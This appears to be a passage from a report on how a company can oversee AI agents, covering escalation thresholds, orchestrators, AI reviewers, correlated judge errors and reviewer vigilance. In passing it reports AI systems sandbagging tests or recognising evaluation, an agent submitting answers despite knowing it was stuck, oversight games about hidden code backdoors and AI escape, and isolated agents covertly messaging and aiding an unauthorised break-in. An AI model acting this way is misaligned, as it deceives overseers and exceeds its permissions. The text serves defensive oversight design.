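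Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice that information is missing. They took 300 software and database tasks and removed or confused three to five facts in each. One task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could put questions to a simulated colleague, which answered only if the question was about one of the planted gaps. The results for four models from spring 2026 were:

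| Model | Gaps missed, database tasks | Needless questions, database tasks | Gaps missed, software tasks | Needless questions, software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |

"Needless" means the share of an agent's questions that weren't about a planted gap, though a real colleague might have found some of those questions sensible. Every task had gaps, so the test can't show how often an agent would bother someone when nothing was missing.

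The GPT models seldom noticed that they lacked anything. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, so an agent that notices a problem may still not raise it. Most gaps also became apparent only during the work. Claude found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts will therefore miss many of the important ones.

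Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard for this test, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 38%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, at 80%. The score is the share of tasks that a model completed in at least one of three attempts, and completing a task requires resolving every gap. A company usually gets one attempt, and a score of 77% means that a single attempt succeeds between 39% and 77% of the time, depending on how much the failures fall on the same tasks. The score also doesn't show how many needless questions a model asked. Models can be trained to do better on both counts. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for good questions, it missed fewer gaps and asked fewer needless questions, and some of the gain carried over between software and database tasks.

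An agent that recognises most of its exceptions may still leave too many errors among the cases it doesn't raise. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them faulty, and each fault that gets through costs $1,000. The agent brings 60 decisions to a person, and 30 of those are faulty. Of the other 940, 20 are faulty, or 2.1%. That is above the 1.9% threshold, so the company would do better to review every decision than to rely on the agent to choose which ones to raise.

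It could also draw up a list of risky kinds of decision. Suppose the list covers 200 decisions, including 30 of the faulty ones, and the agent is equally good at recognising faults on and off the list. With $15 reviews that find 80% of faults, the costs are:

| Decisions a person reviews | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Loss from faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
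| All | 1,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Those on the list | 200 | $3,000 | $26,000 | $29,000 |
| Those the agent asks about | 60 | $900 | $26,000 | $26,900 |
| Those on the list, plus any others the agent asks about | 224 | $3,360 | $16,400 | $19,760 |
| A random 100, afterwards, when half of each loss is recoverable | 100 | $1,500 | $48,000 | $49,500 |

The list and the agent's questions work well together because the list catches some faults that the agent doesn't recognise. If both tend to miss the same faults, combining them helps less. The table also overstates the benefit of reviewing everything, since few people could find 80% of faults across 1,000 reviews. If reviewers found 50%, this option would cost $40,000. The random sample saves hardly anything directly, but it is the only partial method the company can use to find out how many faults the others are missing.

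It is also hard to time the handover to a person. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. They took working controllers, pilots and dispatchers through simulated incidents. Controllers found it hard to justify stepping in early, when there was little evidence of trouble, but if they waited, they had to take over a situation that was already getting worse. Automatic alerts didn't solve this, because designers typically set thresholds that triggered them too early or too late.

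Dekker and Woods also distinguish an anomaly, which is a disturbance in the process, from an exception, which is a judgment that whoever is in charge isn't handling it well. If one of the booking company's agents fails a test, that is an anomaly, and the orchestrator can probably deal with it. If the orchestrator gives the same failing task to a third agent without changing the instructions, a person should know. An alert for every failed test would bury that case among hundreds of others.

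### What people do when they can choose

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action go ahead automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. It also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that some newcomers may simply not have changed the default setting, which asked for approval.

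Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by clarifying a vague request (13%) and getting approval (11%). People most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context (32%), and some of those interruptions probably involved exceptions that Claude had failed to raise. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

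Based on these results, Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes. It expects such a rule to add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and would rather focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and an agent can do permanent damage before anyone steps in. A compromise would be to require approval for every irreversible action. This might add few interruptions, since Claude estimated that only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled from other companies' agents were irreversible.

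Later figures support Anthropic's doubts about constant approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% when the company first described auto mode. Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39%.

None of these percentages measures how well people review. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, and someone who approves without reading approves 100%. An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention at that moment, but not what they missed at other times. A rejected plan may have had a serious fault, or the user may just have wanted something else.

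To measure detection, the company has to know which cases are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and changed one permission prompt in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode's AI check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing a product it wanted to make the default. Even so, 13.6% is far below the 80% in the examples above.

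This result exposes a weakness in the escalation rule. A ten-second glance at a prompt costs about 21 cents. Even with a detection rate of 13.6%, it is worth showing someone any command that has more than a 0.15% chance of being wrong and would lose $1,000 if it were. Many prompts pass that test when judged one at a time, but each one makes the person less likely to catch a dangerous command later, which the rule doesn't take into account. The threshold for interrupting someone should therefore be well above the one calculated for a single prompt.

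### Escalating by risk

An agent that is 99% sure of its answer still has a 1% chance of being wrong, which is far above the 0.04% threshold for a $50,000 loss. High confidence alone is therefore not a good reason to leave a person out. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for medical cases that treats risk and confidence separately. It assigns AI agents with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist to three tiers. Each agent reports a risk level from low to critical, its confidence, its reasons, and whether the case should go higher. A case moves up if any agent in the tier calls for escalation or the tier agrees on it, but the tier above can send it back with comments.

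The agents could also ask for a human clinician, and they often did so when their confidence was high. In most of the cases they sent to a person while their confidence was above 0.90, they had rated the risk as high or critical.

Kim and colleagues report that the system did better than other methods on four of five safety benchmarks. On medical triage (judging how urgently patients need care), it scored 62% with one model, compared with 57% for the next best method. Removing the lowest tier hurt performance most, perhaps because specialists never see a case that tier fails to raise. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians improved triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, which still left four answers in ten wrong. The benchmarks test answers to set cases, which are easier to score than actions in a hospital.

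For the booking company, the most useful part of this design is the separate trigger for risk. But the agents rate the risk themselves, and an agent that doesn't see a danger will rate it low. The company should therefore set some risk levels in advance, for instance by sending any decision that affects a large customer's contract to a person. Someone should also check a sample of the cases a higher tier refused, since a refusal can stop a genuine exception from reaching a person.

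### Relaxing approval as the record grows

Guidance on managing agents followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with contributions from researchers, companies and officials from 13 countries. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. A company can relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable, basing the agent's autonomy on performance data instead of fixing it in advance.

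This is sensible, but it leaves open how long the record should be. If a reviewer examines *n* similar cases and finds no faults, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 / (*n* × *d*). For the company to stop reviewing, that has to be no higher than the escalation threshold, *c* / (*L* × *d*). The detection rate cancels out, which leaves

clean cases needed = 3 × *L* / *c*

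If each review costs $15, the company needs 200 clean cases before it can stop reviewing every case when a mistake would cost $1,000, and 10,000 when a mistake would cost $50,000. For the worker's ordinary fixes, 30 clean cases could be enough, which is less than two days' work. A planner whose mistakes could lose a $50,000 contract would need 1,000 clean decisions if each review costs $150. At five decisions a week, that would take nearly four years, and the company would have replaced the model several times by then. A new model may behave differently, so the company can't simply count the old model's clean decisions toward the new one's total.

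Recent test scores suggest that a company shouldn't shorten this by counting the agent's record as a worker. On long programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, which don't have HiL-Bench's deliberately missing information, Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% and Gemini 4 Argon at 99.2%. On HiL-Bench, the same models score 57% and 62%. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different tasks and at least partly different software to run the agents. But an agent can evidently be almost perfect at well-specified work and still often fail when it has to notice what is missing. HiL-Bench also gives the agent its tasks, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the agent can choose them.

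The record also has to count the agent's mistakes even if someone later corrects them. If a developer fixes every Monday plan without recording the changes, the planner will appear to have an excellent history.

The booking company could build a planning record faster by testing the agent on old decisions. It could give the agent last year's fault reports, along with what the company knew at the time, and ask it to choose. People already know which customers left and which faults mattered, so they can judge dozens of choices in a few days. They would have to make sure the agent couldn't look up what happened next. Success on old cases wouldn't justify letting the agent plan alone when a large contract is at stake, but repeated failure would be a good reason to keep it as a worker.

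## Decide what AI managers and AI reviewers may check in a person's place

Escalation rules limit how many cases reach a person, but a company with dozens of agents may still have more work than its people can check. It can give some of the checking to an orchestrator or to an AI reviewer that only examines what other agents produce.

### What an orchestrator takes off a person's hands

Zhou (2025) argues in *OrchVis* that when a person coordinates groups of agents directly, the effort grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. Zhou therefore recommends that the person deal with one orchestrator, which supervises the other agents and condenses their reports. In Zhou's example, someone planning a trip approves goals for a flight, a hotel and an itinerary. The orchestrator gives each goal to a specialised agent, and a verifier checks the results against conditions such as a price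 limit. If the outbound flight clashes with an evening show, the person sees the conflict and some suggested fixes. Other details stay hidden unless the person opens them.

In the earlier queue, an orchestrator that answered half of the questions would raise the limit from 12 agents to 24.

OrchVis is a design that Zhou had not yet tested with users. It works best for goals that software can check, such as keeping a ticket under $400. A verifier can't check whether the booking company's planner chose the right six faults.

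### How much gets lost between levels

Each extra level is also another place where instructions and reports can go wrong. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this to explain why companies don't grow without limit. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If each handover preserves 90% of those intentions, three handovers preserve 73% (0.9³) and five preserve 59%. Adding a layer lets a company employ more people, but a smaller share of their work serves its aims, and eventually another layer isn't worth having. Williamson cited an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous person's version, and after 18 copies the drawing was recognisably a cat.

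The calculation assumes that every handover loses the same share and that nobody restores it later. Real losses depend on what is passed on. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways of controlling staff. Control over results passed through three levels with little loss, while control over how people behaved showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. If the same is true of agents, the booking company can probably rely on its orchestrator to pass on "every invoice must show the right date". It should be less confident about "ask before you change code that other teams use", and would do better to put that rule into each agent's permissions, where it doesn't depend on a handover.

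There are reasons to expect agents to lose less than people do when they coordinate. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) points out that copies of one model share the same knowledge, can pass on all their working files instead of a summary, and can pursue a common objective without career interests of their own. The paper leaves open whether AI will coordinate better than people, and it cites studies in which current agents coordinated badly. In one, multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. In another, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%.

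Agents running on a strong model can pass facts along a chain with little loss. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed a message containing twelve facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, through six agents in turn. With a strong model, at least 97% of the facts survived in each of the five message formats tested. With a very small model, 61% to 82% survived. Bartlett found that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings by people. The strong model seems to have done much better, although nobody has tested people on Zeng's task.

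The losses grow when agents work on the material instead of repeating it. Zeng cites a study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests the cause was that each stage transformed the content. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even the best models had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions, through infrequent but severe errors.

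*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) estimates how often instructions that one agent writes for another are misunderstood. In 1,012 records of agents working together, about one instruction in sixteen led to work that missed the point, and the other 93.9% got through. At that rate, 73% would get through five handovers, the same share as three handovers at 90% each. The true loss may be smaller, because runs that go wrong tend to contain more handovers and because the calculation treats a partly misunderstood instruction as a total loss. The estimate also depends mainly on two of the five systems in the sample.

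Reports going up may lose more than instructions going down, because a summary has to leave things out. Rong He found that when a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next step only 57% of the time. The paper assumes that each extra level preserves the same share of findings, which would leave 19% after three levels. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since an agent has no reason to mention a useless result.

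An extra level can also protect the work above it. A mistake in a temporary agent's working memory may disappear when that agent finishes, whereas a mistake in the orchestrator's memory stays for the rest of the job. Rong He finds that this can justify two or three levels, even though they lose findings.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limiting damage by never giving an agent more authority than the agent that instructed it. An agent that misunderstands its task can then do no more harm than its manager could have done, but this doesn't help the person in charge notice the misunderstanding.

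### How a summary hides the decisive step

Faults often start well before anyone can see them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between a fault's origin and its first symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In one system, 90% of the runs contained evidence against the mistake, but no agent used it. In another, 20% of the runs failed at the outset because the managing agent gave the group the wrong task.

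An orchestrator that summarised such a run would probably report the final action and omit the contrary evidence, since no agent had treated that evidence as important. The summary would accurately describe what the agents did, but the person reading it would not see the one fact that showed the action was a mistake.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured what happens when later stages depend on a summary. They split the work on mathematics problems into four stages, all run by the same model. The model solved 79.5% of the problems in a single attempt without stages, 55.5% when every stage could see the original problem, and 15% in the worst case, when each stage saw only the previous stage's message. Much of the loss came from one stage, which listed the numbers in the problem but left out how they were related. In a three-stage version, telling that stage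 to keep the relationships cut the loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7.

When only one stage could see the original again, showing it to the stage after the poor summary helped more than showing it to the stage before. The booking company can therefore put its original request next to the orchestrator's report, for both the person and any AI reviewer. It can also require the report to explain how the tasks depend on each other. Bu and colleagues tested fairly small models on mathematics, so the loss may be larger or smaller in other work.

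Showing agents the original request won't help if they don't question what they receive. Zeng replaced one name with a wrong one halfway along the chain, and the wrong name was still there at the end in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message contradicted the name, so the agents had no way to correct it, but they had no reason to trust it either. Tomašev and colleagues say that agents that pass on instructions without questioning them have a "zone of indifference", a term from research on organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. They want agents to challenge a request, or ask for a person, when it is permitted but ambiguous. The person would then get more questions, and answering them would take up some of the time an orchestrator saves.

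The person can also check some of the work behind the summary. In a reply to Williamson, the economists Calvo and Wellisz showed that control loss need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them. Those employees might work less hard when nobody is watching. That isn't the usual problem with agents, but Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested, or deliberately did worse on tests. A company should therefore choose at random which work to check, and the orchestrator shouldn't know the choice in advance.

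### Can one AI direct another?

Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, tested a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the manager of a weaker one, GPT-5-mini. The manager read a fault report and sent the worker to look for particular things in the code. It then wrote a plan from the worker's reports and reviewed the resulting fix, sending it back if necessary. The manager couldn't open the code itself. On 200 real faults in public Python projects, the results were:

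| Arrangement | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| Strong manager directs weak worker | 62% |
| Strong model works alone | 60% |
| Strong manager only reviews the weak worker's results | 53% |
| Weak model works alone | 51% |

The strong manager and weak worker did about as well as the strong model alone, and Liu estimates that they used roughly a fifth as much of that expensive model's output. Having the strong model review finished fixes added only two percentage points to the weak model's result alone, while having it also direct the search and write the plan added another nine. A company that uses a strong model only to approve the work of cheaper agents may therefore miss most of the benefit.

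When the weak model managed a copy of itself, it fixed 21 of 50 faults, compared with 22 when it worked alone. The difference is too small to show that management did harm, but management didn't help, as Ide and Talamàs's model would predict. It also used about five times as much computing.

Liu also found that a manager working from reports can't plan for what the reports leave out. One fix succeeded only because the worker added a setting that wasn't in the plan. Letting the manager read the code didn't solve this. In a small early trial, the manager tended to look at a file and decide that the fault was already fixed. In another early run, it created 317 search tasks for a single fault and crashed the system. A manager therefore also needs a limit on how many tasks it can create.

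Both models were well behind the best available by late 2026, and stronger ones may manage better. Every task came with a fault report and a set of tests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI can direct work towards a goal someone else has set, but it didn't test whether an AI manager can choose goals.

### Can a weaker AI oversee a stronger one?

A company may want to use a cheap model to review everything its best agents produce, or an older model that it trusts more. Research on scalable oversight studies how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to stop it. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess and estimated how often the overseer would succeed against a model 400 points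 above it. With that gap, the stronger side would win ten games in eleven if skill at the game matched general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, through discussion, which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the other model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
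| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping from its company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

These estimates already allow for intermediate overseers. A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Each step is easier than a single jump of 400 points, but every step has to succeed, so the steps' chances of success are multiplied together, as in Williamson's hierarchy. In three of the games, the best number of steps rose with the size of the gap, but in Backdoor Code, two steps were best for some gaps and one for large gaps.

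The booking company shouldn't expect its AI reviewer to fail nine times out of ten, because Engels and colleagues told the stronger models to deceive, while most faults in a plan are honest mistakes. The games were also simple, and the models are now old. The results are more relevant to cases where an agent might conceal something, such as that it got around a permission or didn't do work it reported. For those cases, a company needs evidence the agent can't edit, such as activity logs, and shouldn't rely on a weaker model's opinion of the agent's account.

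Later work suggests that AI can also help a person judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose the correct statement about scientific and technical developments they knew little about. The share who chose correctly rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve (51% before and 49% after).

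Weaker AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Using several AI judges together didn't reliably help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. This beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

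An orchestrator that recommends its own plan is much like the single adviser. The booking company could instead have another agent argue for a different choice of faults and let the person read both cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that criticism written by models has helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invent problems. The researchers could check the answers in those tasks, so the benefit may be smaller for a question of priorities.

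### Two reviewers who miss the same faults

A second AI reviewer can catch more faulty plans if both reviewers must approve each plan, but together they will also reject more sound ones. In the 1980s the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations in which two people must both approve a project with ones in which either can approve it alone. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of faulty plans and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. If both must approve, only 4% of faulty plans get through, but the reviewers reject 19% of sound ones. If either can approve, they reject only 1% of sound plans but let through 36% of faulty ones. An orchestrator can accidentally create this second arrangement if it sends a rejected plan to another reviewer and accepts the more favourable answer.

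The 4% depends on independence. If the reviewers miss exactly the same faults, 20% still get through and the second reviewer has added nothing. Between these extremes,

share of faulty plans that both miss = 0.04 + 0.16 × correlation

where the correlation is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they are identical.

AI reviewers often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, so together they provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. If the two plan reviewers' misses were equally correlated, about 10% of faulty plans would get past both, instead of 4%. Adding more judges with this correlation soon stops helping, since even an unlimited number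 would be worth only about 2.6 independent judges.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap among judges, with ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompts or training runs didn't remove the overlap. But two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Choosing a reviewer from a different developer is therefore worthwhile, as long as nobody treats its approval as independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and judges built specifically to make decisions, including judges from different companies.

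AI reviewers agree when they make the same mistake as well as when they are right, so a company can't discover this overlap by checking how often they agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proposes looking for contradictions that several models share. If two reviewers both accept a statement and its opposite, both are wrong about one of the two claims. This method reveals some shared errors without needing the right answers, but it misses those that don't produce a contradiction.

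Reviewers can also make the same error because they have the same information. If the hotel contracts aren't in the files, every AI reviewer will miss them, whichever company trained it. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes between a critic that rereads a plan and notices that it exceeds capacity, and a specialist that looks up a supplier the plan left out. Giving its reviewer access to sales records may help the booking company more than adding another reviewer that reads the same two pages.

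Reviewers should also have no private contact with the agents they check. Imas and colleagues describe a July 2026 security test in which about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. The roughly 70,000 messages they sent were based on false beliefs about how the test would be graded, and 700 of the agents then helped break into another company's systems without authorisation.

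### Fifty plans and thirty hours

Suppose the company from the 25-hour example now puts an orchestrator over five planners. Each planner writes ten plans a week, for a total of 50, five of them faulty. People have 30 hours a week to review plans and need two hours for each. To favor human review, assume a reviewer catches 80% of the faulty plans they examine, instead of the half assumed earlier.

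Reviewing every plan would take people 100 hours a week. If they review 15 at random instead, those include 1.5 faulty plans on average, and people catch 1.2 of them, or 24% of the week's five faulty plans. If each plan still determines 20 items, the 3.8 faulty plans they miss spoil 76 items a week.

Suppose an AI reviewer first reads all 50 plans and flags 70% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. It flags eight plans, 3.5 of them faulty. People spend 16 hours checking these eight and catch 2.8 of the faulty ones. They spend the other 14 hours on seven plans chosen at random from the 42 that the AI passed, and catch another 0.2. In the same 30 hours, they catch 3.0 of the five faulty plans, or 60%.

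The result depends heavily on how good the AI reviewer is:

| What the AI reviewer does | Flagged plans people review | Random audits | Faulty plans caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI reviewer | 0 | 15 | 24% |
| Flags 70% of faulty and 10% of sound plans | 8 | 7 | 60% |
| The same, but can't recognise two of the five faults | 6.6 | 8.4 | 43% |
| Flags 70% of faulty and 40% of sound plans | 15 of 21.5 | 0 | 39% |
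| Flags 30% of faulty and 10% of sound plans | 6 | 9 | 35% |

The third row describes a week in which two plans are faulty because of something outside the files, such as the contract renewals. In the fourth row, the AI raises so many false alarms that people don't have time to review them all, let alone audit any of the plans it passed. Even the weak reviewer in the last row does better than random selection. An AI reviewer that flagged 10% of faulty plans and 10% of sound ones would leave the figure at 24%, so it would do no harm as long as people still spent all 30 hours.

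The danger is that the company will cut the hours spent on random audits, which are also how it finds out whether the AI reviewer still works. The audits look inefficient if they are judged only by the faulty plans they catch. In the 60% case, people spend about 70 hours on audits for each faulty plan they catch, compared with six hours on flagged plans. Cancelling the audits would save 14 hours a week and lower the share of faulty plans caught only from 60% to 56%. But without them, the company could easily miss a decline in the reviewer's performance. If its detection rate fell from 70% to 30%, the number of flagged plans would fall only from eight to six a week, which could be mistaken for a week with fewer faulty plans. Over 12 weeks, audits would find about seven faulty plans that the reviewer had passed, compared with two or three if it were working well.

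Three months is a long time to use a failing reviewer, so the company should also test the reviewer on old plans, as it could with the planner, and repeat the test whenever either model changes. But it can't just look up which old plans were faulty. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that long-term planning has no ground truth for checking whether a plan was the best one.

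The company could also let the AI reviewer send flagged plans straight back to the planners, so that people could spend all 30 hours on the plans it had passed. If every rewritten plan were sound, this would deal with 79% of the faulty plans, which is better than 60%. If half of the 3.5 faulty plans it sends back were still faulty after the rewrite, the figure would be 44%. The planners would also rewrite four or five sound plans a week and might make some worse.

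AI models are often worse at correcting an error than at noticing it. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied models that reviewed earlier answers to mathematics and science questions. When a model decided not to rely on an earlier answer, it failed to produce a correct one in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and test. The booking company could reasonably let an AI reviewer send back a plan that breaks a rule the company can state in advance, such as a budget limit or a ban on changing the payment system, because software can check whether the new version complies. If the reviewer objects to the plan's choice of faults, a person should decide, since a rewritten plan would have no clearer test of success than the original.

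## Keep supervisors attentive and able to judge

The estimates so far assume a fixed detection rate for reviewers. In the last example, people found 80% of the faulty plans they examined, whether a plan was the first or the fifteenth they read that week. Real reviewers get worse as a shift goes on and as faults become rarer, so when a company schedules 30 hours of review, they can be attentive for much less than that.

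### Long shifts and rare faults

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for brief signals detected fewer of them as time went on. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during half an hour of monotonous work.

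After more than 75 years, psychologists still haven't settled why this happens, as Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) note in an editorial. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes one explanation, in which people can still see the signals but become less willing to report them, partly because they lose motivation. If so, a rested reviewer who is bored will miss faults too.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the hit rate after subtracting false alarms was 58% when half of the images contained a target and 40% when a tenth did.

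A more reliable agent can still let fewer faults through, even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. At the first experiment's rates, someone who examines 1,000 items misses 35 of 500 faults if half of the items are faulty, and three of 10 if 1% are. Each fault is about four times as likely to be missed in the second case, and the same amount of work finds seven faults instead of 465.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other items about as well as when they were more common, but wanted more evidence before saying one was there. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because they kept hearing that there had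 been nothing to find. The biggest shifts came from small studies, so the true average may be lower.

Boredom may explain much of this. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them regularly whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on missed targets.

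Approving an agent's permission prompts is a lot like these tasks, since each decision takes seconds and dangerous prompts are rare. In Anthropic's test with altered prompts, testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session. A two-hour plan review is less like searching for a letter, because it is more varied and the reviewer has to work out what a fault would look like. Still, someone who has approved thirty good plans in a row probably starts the next one expecting to approve it.

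### When the AI answers first

Someone who reviews an agent's work usually sees its answer before forming their own, and a wrong answer can badly mislead them. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced readers of medical images gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong.

More recent studies of agents had similar results. Most people in He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment trusted the faulty plans, and most of the models that professionals submitted in Ma and colleagues' study were circular. According to the HBS AI Institute, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters suggests that professionals can also rely too much on AI in their own field.

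It is often reasonable to put in less effort when an AI is good. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time among projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI raises total output, because the worker can spend less time on each project and complete more of them. If the worker overrates the AI, they spend too little time on each project, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. This result is theoretical, but people do misjudge AI. The paper cites an experiment by the evaluation group METR in which experienced developers believed that AI tools had saved them time, when they had taken 19% longer.

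### What it costs to pay for vigilance

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that even a reviewer who judges the AI correctly will have little reason to check its work once its errors are rare. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Knowledge at Wharton summarises their argument. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

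Suppose each output the reviewer receives is wrong with probability *p*. Reading it carefully costs the reviewer effort worth *c* and catches a fault with probability *d*. The company can't see whether the reviewer has read it, so it pays a bonus *R* whenever the final output is correct. A reviewer who approves everything unread earns the bonus with probability 1 − *p*. One who reads carefully earns it with probability 1 − *p* + *p* × *d*. Reading therefore raises expected pay by *R* × *p* × *d*, and is worth the effort only if

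*R* > *c* / (*p* × *d*)

If errors become ten times rarer, the bonus has to be ten times larger. Nearly all of that money is spent on outputs that would have been correct anyway.

With $15 of effort and an 80% detection rate, the numbers are:

| Chance that an output is wrong | Bonus needed per correct output | Review pays if a fault costs more than (effort visible) | Review pays if a fault costs more than (effort hidden) |
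|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $188 | $188 | $2,300 |
| 1% | $1,875 | $1,875 | $234,000 |
| 0.1% | $18,750 | $18,750 | $23 million |

The last two columns compare careful review with accepting the output unchecked. A company that can see how much effort the reviewer makes can pay $15 for each careful reading, but otherwise it has to pay the bonus on almost every output. When 1% of outputs are wrong and a fault costs $50,000, a careful reading saves $400 on average and takes $15 of effort. But getting the reviewer to make that effort would cost about $1,870 in bonuses, so the company does better to accept the output unchecked. Bastani and Cachon say that such a company might also limit its use of AI, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

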